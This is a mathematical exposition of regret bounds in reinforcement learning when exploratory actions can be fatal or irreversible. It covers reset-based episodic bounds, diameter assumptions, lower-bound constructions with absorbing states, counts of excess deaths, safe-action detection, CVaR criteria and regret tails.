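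*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that an early irreversible mistake can dominate ordinary regret, and that averaging the losses over the states the agent visits softens this effect. The average then shows whether the agent is still learning, which a single unlucky step would otherwise hide. But it does not measure safety, because it leaves out the mistake that matters most. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) avoids the problem by giving the learner an action that sends it back to a random initial state. The paper then judges the learned policy by its performance from the initial states rather than from the learner's current state.

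### The two-world example

Suppose an agent has a safe action and an untested one. In the good world, the untested action gives a reward of 1 every time. In the deadly world, it kills the agent, which gets 0 from that step on. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step in both worlds, so the agent can find out which world it is in only by trying the untested action. There are 1,000 episodes of 10 steps each, or 10,000 steps in total.

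With resets, the agent should try the untested action immediately. If it dies, it earns 0 in the first episode instead of 5, and then takes the safe action in the other 999 episodes. Its regret is 5, an average of 0.005 per episode. If it survives, it keeps taking the new action and has no regret. One death is enough because this agent is given the information that only two worlds are possible. UCBVI does not have this information and would need many more trials.

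Suppose there are no resets, and the agent takes the safe action for $t$ steps and then tries the other one. In the good world, it could have earned 0.5 more at each of those $t$ steps, so it loses $0.5t$ by waiting. In the deadly world, it loses 0.5 at every remaining step, or $0.5(10{,}000 - t)$ in total. The two losses add up to 5,000 for every $t$, so at least one of them is 2,500 or more.

An agent that never tries the action has $t = 10{,}000$ and loses 5,000 in the good world. If the agent chooses $t$ at random, its expected losses in the two worlds still add up to 5,000, so the larger is at least 2,500. The agent can keep both at 2,500 by waiting 5,000 steps before trying the action, or by tossing a coin at the start to decide between trying it immediately and never trying it. Over $T$ steps, the larger expected loss is at least $T/4$, so it grows linearly with $T$.

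| Untested action | World | Loss with resets | Loss without resets | Regret from realised starts, without resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried immediately | Good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tried immediately | Deadly | 5 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Tried after 5,000 steps | Good | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Tried after 5,000 steps | Deadly | 5 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Never tried | Good | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Never tried | Deadly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

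The last column shows regret measured from the state in which each block begins. In every row, it matches the column for an agent with resets. An agent that dies on its first step and stays dead has a regret of 5, the same as if it had been revived 999 times.

The argument goes back to an early version in Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It shows that no single policy can do nearly as well in every environment as the best policy for that environment. In Leike's version, the agent has no safe action. One action leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, and the other to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two. Whichever action the agent takes, it loses the full reward at every step in one of the environments. Leike concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, meaning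 that no algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment. Plaut and colleagues call this example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and use it to show that every guarantee for online learning in MDPs needs some further assumption.

Limited predictions of the future do not solve the problem. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) considers algorithms that receive predictions for the next $k$ steps. In its counterexample, the agent must move to one of two states on its first step and can never leave. Neither state gives any reward until after step $k$, when one of them, chosen at random, starts to give a reward of 1 per step. The predicted rewards are all zero when the agent has to choose. With 10,000 steps and predictions for the next 100, it picks the wrong state half the time and loses about 4,950 in reward on average.

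A prior belief about the two worlds can settle what the agent should do. In the original example, trying the untested action immediately earns 10,000 in the good world and 0 in the deadly one, while the safe action always earns 5,000. An agent maximising expected reward should therefore try the untested action if it puts the probability of death below 50 percent. But its success depends on the belief being right, whereas a regret bound holds in every world the theorem covers. To obtain such a bound without resets, theorists have to exclude one of the worlds, make death reversible, or tell the agent about the action in another way, such as through a mentor.

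Optimism resolves the dilemma in favour of trying, and so does requiring the agent to eventually act optimally. Leike points out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure, so it ends up in a trap if there is one to find.

### Diameter

The older bound of Jaksch and colleagues applies to an agent that never restarts, and it measures the whole loss. Their benchmark is $T\rho^*$, where $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve. An agent's mistakes cannot lower this benchmark. Their algorithm, UCRL2, divides time into "episodes", but these are only periods in which the policy stays fixed. An episode ends when the agent has used some action in some state as often within the episode as in all earlier ones, and the agent then continues from its current state.

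To rule out traps, they assume that the diameter, the expected time of the quickest trip between the two states furthest apart, is finite. If $\tau(s' \mid \pi, s)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from state $s$ to state $s'$, the diameter is

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(s' \mid \pi, s)\big].$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 after $T$ steps is at most

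$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The diameter $D$ plays the same role in the proof as $H$ does in UCBVI's. An agent in a poor state can reach a good one in at most $D$ steps on average and then do whatever it would have done there. Each step's reward is at most 1, so the agent loses at most $D$ in reward on the way, and the good state can be worth at most $D$ more than the poor one. Jaksch and colleagues use this limit on the range of values in their concentration inequalities. Their noise term is of order $D\sqrt T$, apart from a logarithm, while UCBVI's is of order $H\sqrt T$. Both $D$ and $H$ limit how much reward the agent can lose through a mistake, $D$ because the agent can undo the mistake and $H$ because the episode ends.

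Suppose the warehouse has no resets, but the stairwell has a ladder that gives the robot a one-in-twenty chance of climbing out at each step. The robot needs 20 steps on average to get out of the stairwell and 10 to get into it by short cuts, so $D = 20$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound falls below the trivial bound $T$ after about 78 million steps. If the chance of climbing out is one in a thousand, $D$ is 1,000 and the bound falls below $T$ only after about 270 billion steps. Without a ladder, $D$ is infinite and the bound never becomes informative.

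No algorithm can remove this dependence. For any algorithm and any sufficiently large diameter $D$, Jaksch and colleagues construct an MDP where the algorithm's expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ when $T \ge DSA$.

An infinite diameter can cause trouble even without traps, if the model includes states that the agent cannot reach, such as speeds a car is not capable of. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that algorithms like UCRL2 optimistically give such states a high reward and some probability of being reached. The algorithms keep trying to reach them, so their regret grows linearly. The cap protects UCBVI from this because a transition that has not occurred in many trials is likely to have a small probability, and a small chance of gaining at most $H$ is soon not worth pursuing. Without a cap, a small chance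 of a permanently higher reward can remain attractive indefinitely.

With resets, the robot needs no ladder to get out of the stairwell, because it only has to wait for the next episode. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues bound the average travel time by $2H$ steps, but this holds only for states that the agent can be sure of reaching within an episode. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the agent needs about $1/q$ episodes, or $H/q$ steps. When episodes last 10 steps, a state that the agent reaches in one episode out of a hundred is about 1,000 steps away. UCBVI's bound does not grow with this travel time, because it depends on the maximum value of a state, which is still at most $H$.

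An irreversible change does lasting damage only if it lowers the best long-run average reward. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives mixing cream into coffee as an example of an irreversible change that may be just what one wants. Where damaging changes are possible, the thesis rules out sublinear regret in the usual sense, and suggests giving the agent several starts and counting regret over the starts as well as the steps. This brings back the reset, but the thesis conjectures that expected regret would still grow at least in proportion to the number of separate regions that the agent can enter but not leave.

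## Lower bounds built from states that cannot be left

With resets, UCBVI's regret grows like $\sqrt K$. A minimax lower bound limits how much any algorithm could improve on this. Theorists prove such a bound by constructing a family of MDPs that an agent can hardly tell apart but that require different actions, so an algorithm that does well in one does badly in another. In the standard families for episodic problems, the agent risks entering a state it cannot leave until the reset.

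### Many arms and little data

The argument starts with a bandit problem from Osband and Van Roy (2016), *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*. Each of $A$ arms gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$, except for one that does so slightly more often. After $K$ rounds, the agent has tried at least one arm no more than $K/A$ times. The average reward over so few tries is typically off by about $\sqrt{A/K}$, so the agent can't tell whether this arm's probability of reward is $1/2$ or $1/2 + \sqrt{A/K}$. An agent that misses the better arm loses $\sqrt{A/K}$ per round, or $\sqrt{AK}$ in total. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, the better arm could have an advantage of one percentage point, and an agent that missed it would lose about 1,000 in total reward.

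An MDP can be much harder than a bandit with the same number of actions, because it can contain many more arms and each choice can affect rewards for many steps.

### The waiting state and the tree

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues build such an MDP from a waiting state, a tree of choices and two absorbing states, which the agent cannot leave by any action. The good absorbing state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the bad one gives no reward.

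In an example with 30-step episodes and five actions, the agent starts in the waiting state and chooses when to leave it, within the first ten steps. It then arrives at the root of the tree, where each action leads to a different leaf. At the leaf it again chooses among five actions, and a coin toss sends it to the good or the bad state, where it stays until the reset. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from step 13, when even an agent that left at step 10 has arrived, so leaving early brings no advantage. The return is either 18 or 0.

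Of the $10 \times 5 \times 5 = 250$ combinations of moment, leaf and action, 249 lead to the good state with probability 1/2 and one does so with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. The agent knows all this except which combination is the better one. The MDP has only nine states (six in the tree, plus the waiting state and the two absorbing ones), but it behaves like a bandit with 250 arms, each of which gives a reward of 18 or 0.

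In general, the tree has $d$ levels, the agent can leave the waiting state at any of about $H/3$ steps, and the good state gives reward for at least another third of the episode. At least a quarter of the states in the tree are leaves. The number of combinations, $m$, is thus of order $HSA$, and the total reward from the good state, $G$, is of order $H$. The tree can have at most $H/3$ levels, so if there are too many states to fit, the construction uses only as many as do, a number that grows exponentially with $H$.

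### Why no algorithm can find the right combination

Let $f$ be the expected fraction of episodes in which an agent chooses the right combination. Every other episode has an optimality gap of $G\varepsilon$, so the expected regret is $KG\varepsilon(1-f)$. The proof has to show that $f$ is small in at least one of the $m$ possible worlds.

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use a change-of-distribution argument, comparing each world with a reference world in which every combination has a probability of 1/2. The agent tries one combination per episode, so in the reference world the average number of tries per combination is $K/m$. Moving from the reference world to the world where combination $c$ is right changes the agent's data only in the episodes when it tries $c$. If those episodes are few and $\varepsilon$ is small, the agent must behave almost the same in both worlds.

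The Kullback–Leibler divergence makes "almost the same" precise. It measures how well data can distinguish two probability distributions, and is zero if they are identical. Let $N_c$ be the number of times the agent tries $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_0$ the expectation in the reference world. The divergence between the agent's full histories in the two worlds equals $\mathbb{E}_0[N_c]$ times the divergence for a single coin toss, which is at most $4\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon \le 1/4$. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected fraction of episodes spent on $c$ can differ between the worlds by at most the square root of half the divergence. If $f_c$ is this fraction in the world where $c$ is right, then

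$$f_c \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[N_c]}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_0[N_c]}.$$

Averaged over all $m$ worlds, the right-hand side is at most $1/m + \varepsilon\sqrt{2K/m}$. At least one world has a regret no smaller than the average, so

$$\max_c\, \mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{Regret}(K)] \;\ge\; KG\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac1m - \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2K}{m}}\right).$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ makes each wrong choice more costly but the right one easier to find. The best compromise is

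$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac1m\right)\sqrt{\frac mK},$$

which gives a regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt2}\left(1-\frac1m\right)^2 G\sqrt{mK}.$$

The published proof omits the square, but the final theorem still holds. With $G$ of order $H$ and $m$ of order $HSA$, the bound is of order $H\sqrt{HSAK} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}$. By the theorem, for $K \ge HSA$, every algorithm has expected regret at least $\sqrt{H^3SAK}/(48\sqrt6)$ in some MDP of the family.

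For a million episodes of the 30-step example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0056. The agent has about 4,000 tries per combination, and the average of 4,000 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 0.0079, so the agent can't reliably detect a difference of $\varepsilon$. The regret is at least about 50,000, or 0.05 per episode.

If the transitions are the same at every step, the construction cannot favor one particular step, so Darwiche Domingues and colleagues remove the waiting state and start the agent at the root. This leaves about $SA$ combinations with a payoff of order $H$ and lowers the bound to $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$. The waiting state thus accounts for the extra factor of $\sqrt H$ when transitions vary by step. For large $K$, both lower bounds match the best upper bounds up to logarithmic factors.

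### How many bad endings are avoidable

In the example, an episode that ends in the bad state earns 18 less reward than one that ends in the good state, so the regret is 18 times the expected number of bad endings beyond those of the best policy. The best policy ends about 494,000 of the million episodes in the bad state. For any algorithm, there is at least one of the 250 worlds in which it adds about 2,800 or more bad endings. In general, this excess is of order $\sqrt{HSAK}$ when transitions vary by step and $\sqrt{SAK}$ when they do not. An algorithm can avoid the excess in one world by always choosing the right combination for that world, but its regret is then about 100,000 in each of the others.

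### A risk at every step

In the tree, the agent takes one decisive risk per episode. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ bound with a trap that the agent can fall into at every step. Its simplest MDP has two states. One gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other, the trap, gives no reward and has no exit. In the rewarding state, most actions lead to the trap with probability $1/H$. With episodes of 10 steps, this is the 10 percent risk of the warehouse short cut, except that here every action is risky. The right action lowers the risk to $1/H - \varepsilon_0/H^2$, and it can be a different action at each step.

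An agent that falls loses the reward from the rest of the episode, so always choosing wrong actions gives a regret of order $\varepsilon_0$ per episode. To find the right action at a given step, the agent has to detect a difference of $\varepsilon_0/H^2$ between two small risks. The outcome of a single try has a variance of about $1/H$, so this takes on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon_0^2$ tries for each of the $A$ actions. The agent can't do this within $K$ episodes if $\varepsilon_0$ is of order $\sqrt{H^3A/K}$, and its regret is then of order $K\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{H^3AK}$. To extend the bound to more states, Chen and colleagues use $S/2$ independent copies of this construction and start each episode in a random one. The agent has to learn each copy separately, which adds the factor of $\sqrt S$.

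Their bound is a constant times $\min\{\sqrt{H^3SAK},\, HK\}$ and holds for every $K$. When $K$ is small compared with $HSA$, they set $\varepsilon_0$ to $H/2$, so the right action halves the risk of falling. If episodes are long, the best policy then falls in about 39 percent of them, compared with 63 percent for an agent that always chooses wrong actions. The agent has too few episodes to learn even this large difference, so its regret grows in proportion to $K$. Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du prove a similar linear lower bound for small $K$.

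*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also uses absorbing states in its lower bound. It studies MDPs whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known models, so the agent has to learn only $d$ weights at each step, however many states there are. The hard case is a chain of states with two absorbing states, which gives a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. Here $d$ replaces $\sqrt{SA}$, but the dependence on $H$ and $K$ is the same.

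### A bad state only has to last about an episode

Earlier arguments used bad states that the agent could leave. Jaksch and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for agents without resets, using an MDP with one state that gives reward and one that doesn't. The agent switches between them only occasionally, and the diameter $D$ is roughly the time it takes to switch.

In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018) restart this MDP every $H$ steps, with $H$ slightly larger than the switching time. They use it to sketch the $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ bound that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues later proved in full, though *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) finds that simply restarting the older MDP loses a logarithmic factor. An absorbing bad state is thus convenient but not necessary. It makes the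 damage last until the reset, which is the longest possible time in an episodic problem.

Osband and Van Roy explain why longer-lasting damage doesn't raise the bound faster. An earlier paper had claimed a lower bound proportional to a measure of recovery time, rather than to its square root. They suspect that its argument counts losses twice. A bad decision may lose $D$ in future reward, but if the whole loss is counted at the decision, the next $D$ steps in the bad state must add no further loss. The same accounting applies to the tree. The agent can lose a reward of order $H$ through one choice, but it makes only one such choice every $H$ steps. For transitions that don't vary by step, this gives $H\sqrt{SAK} = \sqrt{HSAT}$, not $H\sqrt{SAT}$.

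Osband and Van Roy conjectured that some algorithm could achieve regret of $\sqrt{DSAT}$ without resets, up to logarithmic factors. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, list several algorithms that do so for large $T$ and add one of their own.

### The same tree without resets

Without resets, the diameter of the tree is infinite, so a bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ is uninformative. The agent passes through the tree once and then stays in the good or the bad state forever. It can't use anything it learns, so $\varepsilon$ no longer has to be small to keep the right combination hidden. If $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the right combination always leads to the good state. In the least favourable world, an agent that doesn't know the combination has at most a 1-in-250 chance of choosing it, and any other choice leads to the bad state half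 the time. Over 30 million steps, its expected reward is about 15 million lower than that of an agent that knows the combination.

With a million resets over the same number of steps, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ would make the problem easy, because a single bad ending would rule out a combination. $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller for the family to remain hard, and the lower bound is then only 50,000. The reset limits the loss from each bad ending to 18 and gives the agent another try.

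### Small differences in risk

The lower bound grows like $\sqrt K$ because the family of MDPs changes with $K$. For a million episodes the hidden advantage is 0.0056. If it stayed at 0.0056 for 100 million episodes, the agent would have about 400,000 tries per combination and could find the right one. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, study a fixed MDP while $K$ grows. For algorithms whose regret is sublinear in every MDP of a given class, they prove a lower bound that grows only like $\log K$. It depends on the MDP and can be much smaller in easy ones. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes logarithmic growth as well known for a fixed MDP.

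The lower bound also doesn't show that an agent with resets must keep repeating a mistake that is certain to kill it. In the tree, even the best policy ends in the bad state almost half the time, and the agent only has trouble finding the combination with a slightly smaller risk. Suppose instead that one of the 250 combinations always led to the bad state and the others did so half the time. Twenty tries of the deadly combination would all end in the bad state, which would happen with any other combination only about once in a million sets of twenty tries. The agent could then abandon the deadly combination, with an expected regret of 180 from those tries.

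The tree also offers no safe option. If the agent could take a guaranteed return of 9 and never enter the bad state, it would lose only 0.1 per episode compared with the best policy, or 100,000 in regret over a million episodes. To reduce that regret, it would have to give up the safe option and search for a combination that still leads to the bad state 49 percent of the time.

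## How many fatal episodes a regret bound allows

In the tree, each avoidable bad ending added 18 to the regret. If an episode has a return of 1 when the agent survives and 0 when it dies, regret counts deaths directly. Let $p_k$ be the probability of death under the policy that the agent follows in episode $k$, and $p^*$ the probability under the best policy. The values of the two policies are $1-p_k$ and $1-p^*$, so

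$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - p^*).$$

Regret here is the expected number of deaths beyond those of the best policy. If the best policy has a 1 percent risk of death per episode, an agent that follows it for a million episodes dies about 10,000 times with zero regret. Regret includes every expected death only if some policy has no risk of death.

With 10 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, $\sqrt{SAK}$ is about 7,100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best possible guarantee allows that many excess deaths, or 0.7 percent of episodes. Over a hundred million episodes, it allows about 71,000. The total doesn't show when the deaths occur. Limiting how often severe gaps recur requires a different kind of guarantee.

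### Counts from UCBVI's theorems

UCBVI's theorems give explicit constants and cover returns of up to $H$. If episodes last 10 steps and surviving one is worth a return of 10, dividing the regret by 10 gives the number of excess deaths. For the same million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, Theorem 1 then allows about 919 million excess deaths, including 12 million from its leading term.

The bound falls below the trivial bound $KH$, which allows a death in every episode, only after about 2.2 billion episodes. The permitted rate of excess deaths falls to 1 percent after about four trillion episodes. Theorem 2 falls below $KH$ after about 18 billion episodes. These figures use the constants as Azar and colleagues printed them. Including the missing factor of $e$ raises the 2.2 billion to 8.4 billion. The corresponding theorem of Drago and colleagues, which has smaller constants and includes the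 $e$, falls below $KH$ after about 480 million episodes.

The bonus is large enough to keep a deadly action attractive for a long time. Suppose one action always kills, and UCBVI has already learned that death is worth nothing and that a safe alternative is worth $H/2$. The fatal action can still look better as long as its bonus exceeds $H/2$:

$$\frac{7HL}{\sqrt N} > \frac H2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N < 196\,L^2.$$

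For $L = 30$, or about 214 million episodes here, the agent may try the fatal action 176,400 times. For a million episodes, it may do so about 119,000 times.

These are worst-case constants, and smaller bonuses also work. With the simple bonus of Drago and colleagues, the limit is $16L^2$, or 14,400 tries for $L = 30$. The variance-based bonus of Azar and colleagues drops below $H/2$ after about 390 tries, because the outcome of an always-fatal action never varies. The refined version does so after about 200. Tuning the bonus by experiment can make it smaller still, but the theorem then no longer applies.

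### Clear differences in risk

Excess deaths grow much more slowly than $\sqrt K$ if the differences in risk stay fixed as $K$ grows. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, define the gap of an action as the expected return that the agent loses by taking it once and then acting in the best possible way. When the return is survival, the gap is the extra probability of death. For returns of at most 1, their algorithm, StrongEuler, has regret of at most a constant times

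$$\left(\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{never optimal}} \frac{H}{\mathrm{gap}(s,a)} + \frac{H\,|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}} + H^4SA\max(S,H)\,\log\frac{MH}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}}\right)\log\frac{MT}{\delta},$$

where $M = (SAH)^2$, $|Z_{\mathrm{opt}}|$ is the number of state-action pairs that are optimal at some step, and $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$ is the smallest gap that isn't zero.

Suppose each state has one safe action and four that always kill, so every gap is 1. The first two terms then total about 16,000 over a million episodes, and a hundred times as many episodes would raise that total by only 15 percent. But the third term, which covers the early episodes when the estimates are still poor, is about 2.3 billion before constants. So over a million episodes, the logarithmic bound is no more useful than UCBVI's.

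Because of the second term, one slightly suboptimal action anywhere in the MDP can raise the bound for every optimal action. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that StrongEuler and other recent optimistic algorithms can't avoid a similar term.

### Detecting a rare risk

An action that kills the agent once in a thousand tries looks safe for a long time. If an action kills with probability $p$ on each try, the agent survives $n$ tries with probability $(1-p)^n$. This equals 0.05 when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ tries without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$. It therefore takes about 300 tries without a death to rule out a risk of 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent. An action with a risk just under 1 percent, taken once in each of a million episodes, would kill the agent almost 10,000 times.

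In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study how many deaths it takes to find the dangerous actions, separately from reward. They argue that deciding whether an action is safe is easier than finding the best one. Their simplest rule applies to a bandit and tolerates no risk, so the agent permanently drops any arm that has caused damage once. If damage means death, the number of deaths cannot exceed the number of unsafe arms, however long the agent runs. The expected number of tries of unsafe arms is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over those arms, where $\mu_a$ is the probability that arm $a$ causes damage.

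This rule also discards actions whose risk is worth taking. In the tree, every combination sometimes leads to the bad state, so the agent would drop all 250 after 250 bad endings and have none left to choose.

Castellano and colleagues therefore give a second rule, which tolerates a risk of up to $\mu$. It tests the hypothesis that an arm's risk is $\mu$ against the hypothesis that it is $\mu - \varepsilon$. For $\mu = 1$ percent and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ percent, each death adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the evidence against the arm and each survival subtracts about 0.005, so one death offsets about 138 survivals. The agent drops the arm when the evidence reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ limits the probability of dropping an arm with a risk of $\mu - \varepsilon$ or less. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 3.0.

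An arm that always kills reaches this threshold after five deaths. The worst case is an arm with a risk only just above 1 percent. The expected number of tries is then at most

$$1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\, \mu-\varepsilon)} \approx 1{,}540,$$

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses for a single try. About 15 of those tries end in death. If $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1 percent, the agent needs about 55,000 tries and 550 deaths. The rule guarantees nothing about arms with a risk between $\mu - \varepsilon$ and $\mu$.

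In an MDP, damage may appear several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues count an action as unsafe if it can cause damage immediately or can lead to a state where every action is unsafe. With zero tolerance, their learner finds all unsafe actions after an expected $O((\ell+1)\,SA\log(SA+1)/\rho)$ tries, where $\ell$ is the longest delay before damage can appear and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. But this learner can try any action in any state at will, which is a much stronger ability than resetting to the start.

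Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study ordinary episodes in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. Each action has an average cost between 0 and 1. An action is safe if its average cost is below a known threshold and it leads only to states that have a safe action. The agent knows that a safe policy exists, but it isn't given one and doesn't know the costs. The total violation is the sum of only the amounts above the threshold, so cautious steps can't offset dangerous ones.

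Zuo and colleagues' algorithm keeps total violations to order $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 121,000 in the running example before constants. If unsafe costs exceed the threshold by a fixed margin, violations grow only as a power of $\log K$. They also prove a lower bound on regret, which shows that no algorithm can find out which actions are unsafe without incurring some regret. That regret is high when the margins are small or when an action only rarely leads to a state with no safe way to continue.

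### Averages within an episode

Because values are averages, a policy with a 1 percent risk of death has an optimality gap of only 0.01 if a safe policy exists, and a hundred episodes with this risk add as much regret as one certain death. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives more weight to the bad outcomes. At level $\tau$, it is the average return over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define it for a return $X$ as

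$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \sup_b \left( b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - X,\, 0)\big] \right).$$

If $X$ is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and death has probability $p$, this equals $1 - \min(1, p/\tau)$. At $\tau = 1$ percent, a 1 percent risk of death counts as a full death and a 0.1 percent risk as a tenth of one.

CVaR can change which policy is best. Suppose a safe policy always returns 0.5, while a risky one returns 0 in the 1 percent of episodes that are fatal and 1 in the rest. The risky policy has the higher average, 0.99. At $\tau = 1$ percent its CVaR is 0, so the safe policy is better. At $\tau = 5$ percent its CVaR is 0.8, so the risky policy is better. When only survival matters, CVaR never reverses the order of two policies. It magnifies differences between risks below $\tau$, but risks above $\tau$ all give the same CVaR. At $\tau = 1$ percent, a policy with a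 1 percent risk of death therefore scores no better than one with a 50 percent risk.

CVaR regret replaces each value in the definition of regret with a CVaR. Wang and colleagues credit the first bound to *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and give its order as $\sqrt{S^3AHK}/\tau$. Their own algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, achieves $\sqrt{SAK}/\tau$ for returns of at most 1, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm must track the reward earned so far in the episode, because the risks an agent should take depend on how much it has already earned.

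They also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$. The hard case has two actions, one that fails with probability $\tau$ and one that fails slightly less often. The two are difficult to tell apart, but dividing by $\tau$ magnifies the difference between their failure probabilities.

In the running example with $\tau = 1$ percent, the upper bound is about 707,000 and the lower bound about 71,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If every policy the agent uses has a risk below 1 percent, multiplying these figures by $\tau$ converts them into excess deaths. The upper bound then allows about 7,100, the same as ordinary regret, and the lower bound corresponds to about 710.

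Wang and colleagues close this gap only for returns with a continuous distribution, so their result does not cover a return that is either 0 or 1. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) drops that assumption for the leading term of the bound.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies two stricter criteria. Iterated CVaR measures the worst outcomes at every step instead of once per episode. The worst-path criterion scores a policy only by the worst return that can occur, so a policy with any chance of death has a value of zero.

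Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". CVaR-UCBVI still assigns optimistic values to actions it has rarely tried, and an episode in which death is certain still adds at most 1 to the regret. The CVaR criterion changes which policy the agent is looking for, but the agent can still die many times while finding it.

### Unlucky runs

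A regret bound that holds with probability 0.95 allows any number of deaths, up to one per episode, in one run out of twenty. A smaller failure probability $\delta$ makes such runs rarer and raises the bound only slightly, but each choice of $\delta$ bounds regret at only one point of its distribution. Two algorithms with the same expected number of deaths can also differ greatly in how bad their worst runs are.

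In bandits, the algorithms with the lowest expected regret have surprisingly bad worst runs. They explore only as much as needed, so if the best arm does badly in its first few tries, they may rarely choose it for a long time. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) builds on a lower bound by Fan and Glynn for all algorithms whose expected regret is asymptotically optimal, including the constant.

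Suppose one arm is fatal 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent. By the formula, in long runs, the probability of playing the worse arm more than $x$ times falls no faster than about $x^{-1.18}$ (the exponent is $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.02$). A run with ten times as many bad choices is therefore at most about 15 times less likely. Panda and Agrawal prove that one such algorithm matches the lower bound when rewards take finitely many values. The result doesn't apply to UCBVI, because UCBVI explores far more than these algorithms do, but it is a reason to be cautious about shrinking UCBVI's bonus to reduce average regret.

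Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, go the other way and enlarge the bonus. In their version of UCBVI, the bonus contains a term $\mu K^\alpha$ in place of the usual logarithm, where $\mu > 0$ and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 are settings of the algorithm. For $x$ above $H + m$, they prove

$$\Pr(\mathrm{Regret}(K) \ge x) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{3\,(x - H - m)^2}{4H(H+1)(2H+1)K}\right) + SAHK\,e^{-2\mu K^\alpha},$$

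$$m = \frac{128\,H^3SA\,(0.5\,S\ln 2 + \mu K^\alpha)}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}}.$$

The first term falls as quickly as the tail of a bell curve once $x$ is well above $m$. The second term covers runs in which the estimates are badly wrong, and it doesn't depend on $x$. A larger $\alpha$ makes such runs rarer but raises $m$ and therefore the bound on expected regret.

In the running example, the second term is 0.05 when $\mu K^\alpha$ is about 11.5. With $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, $\mu K^\alpha$ is 1,000 and the second term is nearly zero, but $m$ becomes 67 times larger. When exploration can be fatal, protecting against very bad runs may therefore cause more deaths in ordinary ones.

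For a million episodes, $m$ is again too large to be informative. With returns of up to 10 and a smallest gap of 1, it exceeds 22 million even without the exploration term, while the regret can't exceed 10 million. The proof sketch in the same paper gives a larger $m$, with $H^6$ in place of $H^3$.

*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to the regret of a whole run instead of the return of an episode. The resulting measure is the average regret in, for example, the worst 5 percent of runs, when the MDP is drawn from a distribution chosen to be as difficult as possible.

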